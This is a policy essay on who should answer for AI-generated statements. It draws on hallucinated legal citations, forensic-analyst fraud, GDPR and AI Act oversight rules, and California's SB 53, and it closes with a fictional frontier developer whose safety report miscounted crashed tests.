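Lawyers' filings offer an unusual chance to observe many signers, because a reader can check whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-generated falsehoods. It contained 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

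The running total can only grow, but the number of new cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had found 117 for the fourth quarter. That number will rise, because the quarter was not over and some decisions take time to find. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools.

Even while the count of court filings with invented citations was rising, it did not show that signing was useless. If AI systems put invented citations into 10,000 draft filings one year and signers remove them from 99 per cent, a hundred bad filings reach the courts. If ten times as many people use AI the next year and signers still catch 99 per cent, a thousand bad filings reach the courts, even though signers have corrected ten times as many drafts.

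Nobody knows how many errors signers catch or miss. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers court decisions, not all fake citations, so it leaves out errors that signers removed before filing and errors that nobody noticed. It also includes some cases in which a party alleged that someone had used AI but the court did not confirm it. Signers probably remove many errors before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools gave false or misleading answers between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, even though they looked up real documents first. If lawyers had filed everything such tools produced, the courts would probably have seen far more than 2,334 cases.

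Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They also have to sign their filings, but may lack access to legal databases or not know that a chatbot can invent a case. This suggests, but does not prove, that a signature works better when the signer has the means to check. Self-represented people may also use AI more often, or judges may find their errors more easily.

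The falling count is equally hard to interpret. Some lawyers must have become more careful because of the many penalties judges have imposed since *Mata v. Avianca*. But better tools, or a shift towards errors that are harder to spot, could produce the same decline even if no lawyer checked anything. Measuring the effect of signing would require comparing AI drafts with the versions lawyers filed and counting the errors the lawyers removed.

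A signer can miss errors even after a warning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with AI without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. They had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Again it was the defendants who found the errors, although the plaintiffs' lawyers had every reason to check the brief the second time.

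### Questioning analysts in court

In *Melendez-Diaz*, the Supreme Court predicted that confrontation would "weed out not only the fraudulent analyst, but the incompetent one as well". The decision led defence lawyers to ask for more analysts to testify. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting two years later in *Bullcoming*, wrote that orders for New Mexico's analysts to testify in impaired-driving cases had risen by 71 per cent between 2008 and 2010, to 1,600. Many of those orders would not have led to any questioning, because a defendant can plead guilty on the morning of the trial, after the analyst has arrived. The figure is therefore a better measure of the burden on the laboratory than of scrutiny of its analysts' work.

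The Court's prediction did not hold for Annie Dookhan, a chemist in the same Massachusetts state laboratory that had issued the certificates in *Melendez-Diaz*. She sometimes identified drugs by looking at them instead of testing them, and contaminated samples to make them match her reports. She kept doing this after the decision, during a period when she also testified in court. Defence lawyers could ask her about her methods, but she could lie about them, and the paperwork supported her account.

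Her coworkers were the first to find signs of her fraud. Colleagues noticed that she processed far more samples than anyone else. In 2011 supervisors discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out, and had forged a colleague's initials to cover this up. She confessed when state police questioned her in 2012. At another Massachusetts laboratory, the chemist Sonja Farak had been taking drugs from the samples for years. She was arrested in January 2013 after a colleague could not find some of the evidence.

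Cross-examination exposed neither chemist, and the threat of it did not deter them. An inventory of samples revealed fraud that a trial had missed. We can't tell from these two cases how many other frauds cross-examination prevented, because an analyst who considers inventing a result and decides against it leaves no record.

Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld examined a larger set of failures in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009). They read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts had testified for the prosecution against people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 82 trials (60 per cent), an analyst had misstated the scientific data or drawn a conclusion that the data did not support. Defence lawyers rarely questioned the analysts about the invalid testimony and rarely had an expert of their own.

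Every defendant in the study had been wrongly convicted, so the 60 per cent figure cannot be applied to ordinary trials, and the study could not include cases in which good questioning led to an acquittal. It still shows how cross-examination fails. The analysts testified under oath, and the lawyers had the right to challenge them but mostly did not know what to ask.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the right questions in cross-examination can change jurors' minds. William Thompson and Nicholas Scurich (2019) gave people at a county courthouse a hypothetical case in which a dentist matched a bite mark to the defendant. In some versions the dentist admitted under cross-examination that the match was a subjective judgment, or that he had known other facts about the case that could have biased him. Jurors who heard either admission found him less credible and were less likely to convict.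 But there was no real bite mark, so the experiment could not show whether the admissions made jurors more accurate or would have made them doubt a correct match just as readily.

*Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015), by Jacqueline Austin and Margaret Bull Kovera, tested whether cross-examination helps jurors notice a flaw in the study an expert relies on. The study either had a control group or lacked one. Jurors were better at recognising that the control group was missing when the lawyer's questions drew on an understanding of scientific method. To challenge an AI system's output in a similar way, a lawyer would need to know enough to ask how the system performed on similar cases, and would need the validation records to check whether the witness's answer was true.

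## How oversight rules should assign the duty to answer

A legislature can require a human to take part so that someone answers for an AI system's output. But people can easily satisfy such a rule without checking anything, as the mass-signed foreclosure papers and insurance denials showed. European courts and regulators have spent several years deciding how much a human must do for their involvement to count.

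### When a human counts in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR does not cover police and prosecutors investigating or prosecuting crimes, as Coleman notes, so Article 22 would not help the defendant in the automated DNA case.

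Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can argue that it does not apply if an employee takes some part in the decision. This gives the organisation a reason to add an employee who does very little.

Uber relied on this argument after it closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software looked for signs of fraud, and two employees from a specialist team had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 a court accepted Uber's description of this procedure and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

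In April 2023 an appeal court sided with three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced these decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account.

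Uber described the same procedure to both courts, but the appeal judges wanted evidence of what the two employees had actually done. An interview is useful evidence because it can bring out facts the software lacks. A driver accused of taking detours to inflate fares may know the usual road was closed. But a company could also interview every driver and still follow the software's recommendation every time.

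WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* mentions another gap in the evidence, the lack of examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before making the final decision. Data on how often reviewers overrule the software would also help, although a low number could mean either that the reviewers are passive or that the software is good. A company could find out which by planting false alarms among the real ones and counting how many of the false ones its reviewers reject.

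Even after the drivers won, Uber did not give two of them the explanation the court had ordered. WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023) reports that the penalty grew by €4,000 a day, so by October 2023 the total amounted to 146 days of delay.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a wider group of suspensions between 2018 and 2022. Some drivers were suspended temporarily for suspected fraud, and others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint, wrote in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority had found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Euronext reports that Uber denies ever having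 automated permanent deactivations.

If the fine stands, leaving humans out will cost a company far more than employing reviewers. But a large fine could encourage companies to employ reviewers who merely approve what the software recommends, unless courts keep asking for evidence of what reviewers do.

### Who has the reasons

Sometimes the organisation that makes a decision cannot explain it because another company produced the score behind it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. According to the CJEU (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret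 and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

This left OQ with nobody who could answer her. SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, denied making a decision, and the lender that made the decision would not normally know how the score was calculated. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

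The same reasoning would be useful outside lending. A company that produces a decisive statement should have to answer questions about it, even if another organisation acts on it. The ruling is less helpful when a score is only one of several things a lender considers, because the court did not say how much influence a score needs before a lender "draws strongly" on it.

A second case concerned how much a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure it actually used so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but the company might, for example,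 tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it gave the customer and the result of the actual assessment. This prevents a company from giving a plausible explanation of a score it never used.

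The judgment brings explanation closer to answerability, because the customer gets something to dispute. A customer who learns that an old address lowered their score can ask the company to correct it. But the company could explain how much weight it gives addresses without giving any reason to believe that people at that address are less likely to pay.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates oversight before a dispute arises. Its main requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. A 2026 amendment that entered into force on 27 July delayed those requirements, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems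 built into products.

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them.

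Together these requirements come close to meaningful human review, which is review by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to reject the machine's output. Neither article mentions time, which Cigna's doctors lacked, although the "necessary support" in Article 26 could include it.

The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 14 unchanged. It rewrote a general duty to train staff in using AI, so companies no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of understanding. But Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent.

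Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people, so a person who disputes the match could find out whom to question.

But Uber's procedure also required two employees to agree. How much the second check helps depends on how independently they work. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 per cent of the wrong matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), but if the second reviewer always follows the first, the figure stays at 30 per cent. The true figure will probably be in between, even if they check separately, because two people looking at similar faces tend to make the same mistake.

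Member states and the EU may also exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match can do some of its worst harm in those settings. Article 26 offers some protection by barring police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from a system that searches recorded material.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain decisions and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. In the SCHUFA case, however, the deployer lacked the information needed to explain the decision. Article 13 partly solves this problem by requiring the provider to give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output, but the deployer's explanation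 will still be poor if those instructions are.

### Blaming the nearest human

Both European laws depend on a human who works close to the machine and can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

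One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and early accounts blamed them for the accident.

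A presidential commission later found that an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned of this danger thirteen months earlier. Operators at another plant had made a similar mistake, and the engineer wanted the company to send its customers clear new instructions, but it sent none. If a rule had made only the operators answer for the accident, an investigator could have learned what they thought the light meant, but not that the supplier had known about the problem.

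Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and the experiments on human reviewers largely support this. Green also argues that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can defend a poor system by saying that a human makes the final decision, and both the agency and the supplier can then blame that human. Coleman cites the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider's similar warning that, at worst, "a human in the loop shields the creator from liability".

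In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, even though its maker kept the calculation secret. The court allowed this partly because judges would use their own discretion and see written warnings about the program. The judge sentencing Eric Loomis was free to ignore his score but could not tell him how the program had calculated it.

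Before an agency uses a tool, Green would require it to show that the tool is suitable and that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. The Uber appeal court asked for similar evidence, but only after the drivers had lost their accounts. A drawback of Green's proposal is that agencies may have to rely on unaided officials for longer, and officials make mistakes too. In the simulated flights, students with a fallible monitor did slightly better overall than students without one. An agency that applies Green's test should therefore compare the tool and its reviewer with the officials they would replace.

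### Deciding what the human is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price respond to such criticism by arguing that rules often require a human without specifying the human's purpose. The human might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, treat people with dignity, bear responsibility, slow the process down, help people deal with the system, stand in for human values, or preserve someone's job.

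These jobs need different people, because one person may not be able to listen patiently to complaints, find a coding mistake and explain a decision to a worried applicant. Crootof, Kaminski and Price say lawmakers should choose the job first and then give the person what they need to do it. They also warn against giving each task to whichever seems better at it, the human or the machine. As Coleman quotes them, the human and machine parts of a system "interact with, hamper, or amplify each other's weaknesses".

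This answers part of Green's second objection. If a law requires a human only to hear complaints, an agency can't honestly claim that this person will catch the system's errors. But giving someone a duty doesn't make them able to perform it, so Green's demand for evidence still applies. Reviewers who are supposed to correct errors could be tested on planted errors, and a regulator could ask people who are supposed to give reasons to defend a sample of real decisions.

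A human who is there only to bear responsibility is in the position Elish describes. Anyone who must answer for a statement also needs access to the reasons for it and enough power to change it.

### What frontier developers answer for now

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, often called frontier developers, publish many claims about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates some of these claims. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

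California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how the developer manages them. A false statement does not break this rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

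Under SB 53, the company answers for its statements mainly to the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. No executive has to sign the statements. The report on a new model must include a way to contact the developer, but the law does not require the developer to reply. The law also protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers, so an employee who knows that a safety claim is false has some protection if they say so.

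How the good-faith exception applies to AI-drafted statements is debatable. A company that sends a regulator an unchecked draft may sincerely believe it. Whether that belief was reasonable should depend on what the company knew about the drafting system's errors and how easily it could have checked for them.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request documents and further information from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. This dialogue allows the discussion that Kun finds missing from much writing on accountable AI. The people legally authorised to represent the developer must supply the information. Lawyers may do so on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains "fully responsible" if the information is wrong or misleading. The answers may therefore come from a lawyer who has never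 seen a test of the model. If they are insufficient, the Commission can check them by having the model evaluated.

### An invented safety report

In a fictional example, Larkfield, a large frontier developer, sends a regulator a safety report every three months. It uses another company's program to draft the report from its test logs. One draft includes the sentence "The model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons in any of 400 tests." An employee spends an afternoon reviewing the draft and confirms that the number 400 matches the summary file. The chief safety officer approves the report.

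A month later the regulator asks how Larkfield knows this. An engineer opens the full logs and finds that 40 of the tests crashed before the model answered. The drafting program had counted each missing answer as a refusal to help.

The tests that crashed were the 40 longest tasks, the only ones that resembled a real weapons project, so Larkfield has no results for the tasks that should worry the regulator most. Losing 40 tests at random would hardly have mattered. When *n* independent tests find no failures, a rough upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3/*n*, which is 0.75 per cent for 400 tests and 0.83 per cent for 360. The engineer also discovers that the tests used an earlier version of the model than the one Larkfield released.

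The regulator's question now has several parts, which different people can answer. The engineer can explain the crashes. The manager who released the model knows how the two versions differ. The chief safety officer can decide whether to restrict the model until someone repeats the tests, and the company that made the drafting program can check whether the program has miscounted missing answers for other customers.

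### Five ways to assign the duty

It would be unfair to make the final reviewer answer for all of Larkfield's report, though such a rule would take little effort to apply and the regulator would know whom to call. The reviewer checked a number against a summary that contained the same mistake, and had neither the full logs nor the power to stop a release. The reviewer can still explain what they checked.

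A **named senior officer** has more power. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify that, to their knowledge, a company's financial report contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to them, because otherwise they could escape blame by remaining ignorant.

Executives who sign such certificates can still be hard to punish. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act, over an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Larkfield's chief safety officer could similarly say that nobody had mentioned the crashes. A duty to find out and respond once the regulator has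 asked would be easier to enforce.

The **deploying institution**, Larkfield, holds most of the records, can correct the report and restrict the model, and can pay a large fine. Making it answer also puts the burden on the organisation that gains from using the drafting program. However, an institution can reply with a bare denial, as Air Canada did, so it should also have to prepare its answers properly, as Rule 30(b)(6) requires of companies in US civil cases.

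The **developer** in this example, the maker of the drafting program, knows how the program treats missing data but has never seen Larkfield's tests, so it cannot defend the claim about biological weapons. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, but the original provider must ordinarily tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access. A similar duty may suit the developer better, requiring it to give Larkfield this information but not to answer to the regulator for every report. If Larkfield had built the program itself, it would have to answer for the program too.

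Under the last arrangement, **several people each answer for what they know**. The EU's 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility in a similar way. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to split responsibility for the most serious risks among people who oversee risk management, people who manage particular risks, people who support and monitor that work, and people who check that it is adequate.

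This gives the regulator the best-informed answers, but errors can arise where one person's work depends on another's. Larkfield's engineer could vouch for the logs, and the reviewer could vouch that the report matches the summary. Both would be right, but nobody would have checked that the summary matched the logs. It also takes more staff time. If six people each spend half a day confirming their part, each report takes three working days of staff time to approve, or twelve days a year. Larkfield can easily spare that, but a small business could not do the same for every answer its chatbot gives.

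| Who answers | Knowledge | Power to correct | Exposure to sanction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reviewer | The draft and whatever they opened | Can refuse to approve the report, but seldom stop a release | Often greater than their control | Low, unless the review is thorough |
| Named senior officer | Mostly what staff report | Can order new tests, correct the report and restrict the model | Personal, but ignorance may be a defence | Moderate, mainly for briefings and controls |
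| Deploying institution | Most of the records, spread among many people | Full power over its own statements | Large fines, though no individual may feel them | Falls on the organisation that benefits |
| Developer of the drafting program | Design and known faults, but not this case | Can repair the program, but not the report | Depends on its contract and the law | Low for shared documentation, high for separate disputes |
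| Several people | The most detailed | Each can correct only their own part | Spread out, so each may blame another | Highest in staff time |

Oversight rules should start with the institution, because it can respond to the regulator even after staff leave, but it needs help from some of the others. For a report like Larkfield's, a rule could place the duty on the company and require it to name a senior officer who must obtain an answer and can correct or withdraw the report. The rule would also require a record of who can support each important claim and which data they used. Somebody would have to compare the finished claims with the original data, since the error in Larkfield's report arose between the two.

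The rule should also cover what happens when someone refuses to support a claim. The AI Act has a useful model. It requires some foreign providers to have an authorised representative in the EU. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations must resign and tell the authorities why. An engineer should not have to resign over one sentence in a report, but the rule could require the company to record the refusal and show the record to the regulator on request. Otherwise Larkfield could keep asking until it found a colleague willing to approve the sentence.

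Larkfield should face a smaller penalty for an honest mistake it corrects quickly than for silence or a false answer, because people who expect the same punishment either way have less reason to report their own errors. If nobody at Larkfield can support the claim about 400 tests by a fixed deadline, the company should have to withdraw the claim and tell everyone who received the report, even if the claim might be true.

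Most AI statements need much less than this. When a shop's chatbot gives the wrong refund period, any employee who can read the policy and correct the mistake can answer for the shop.
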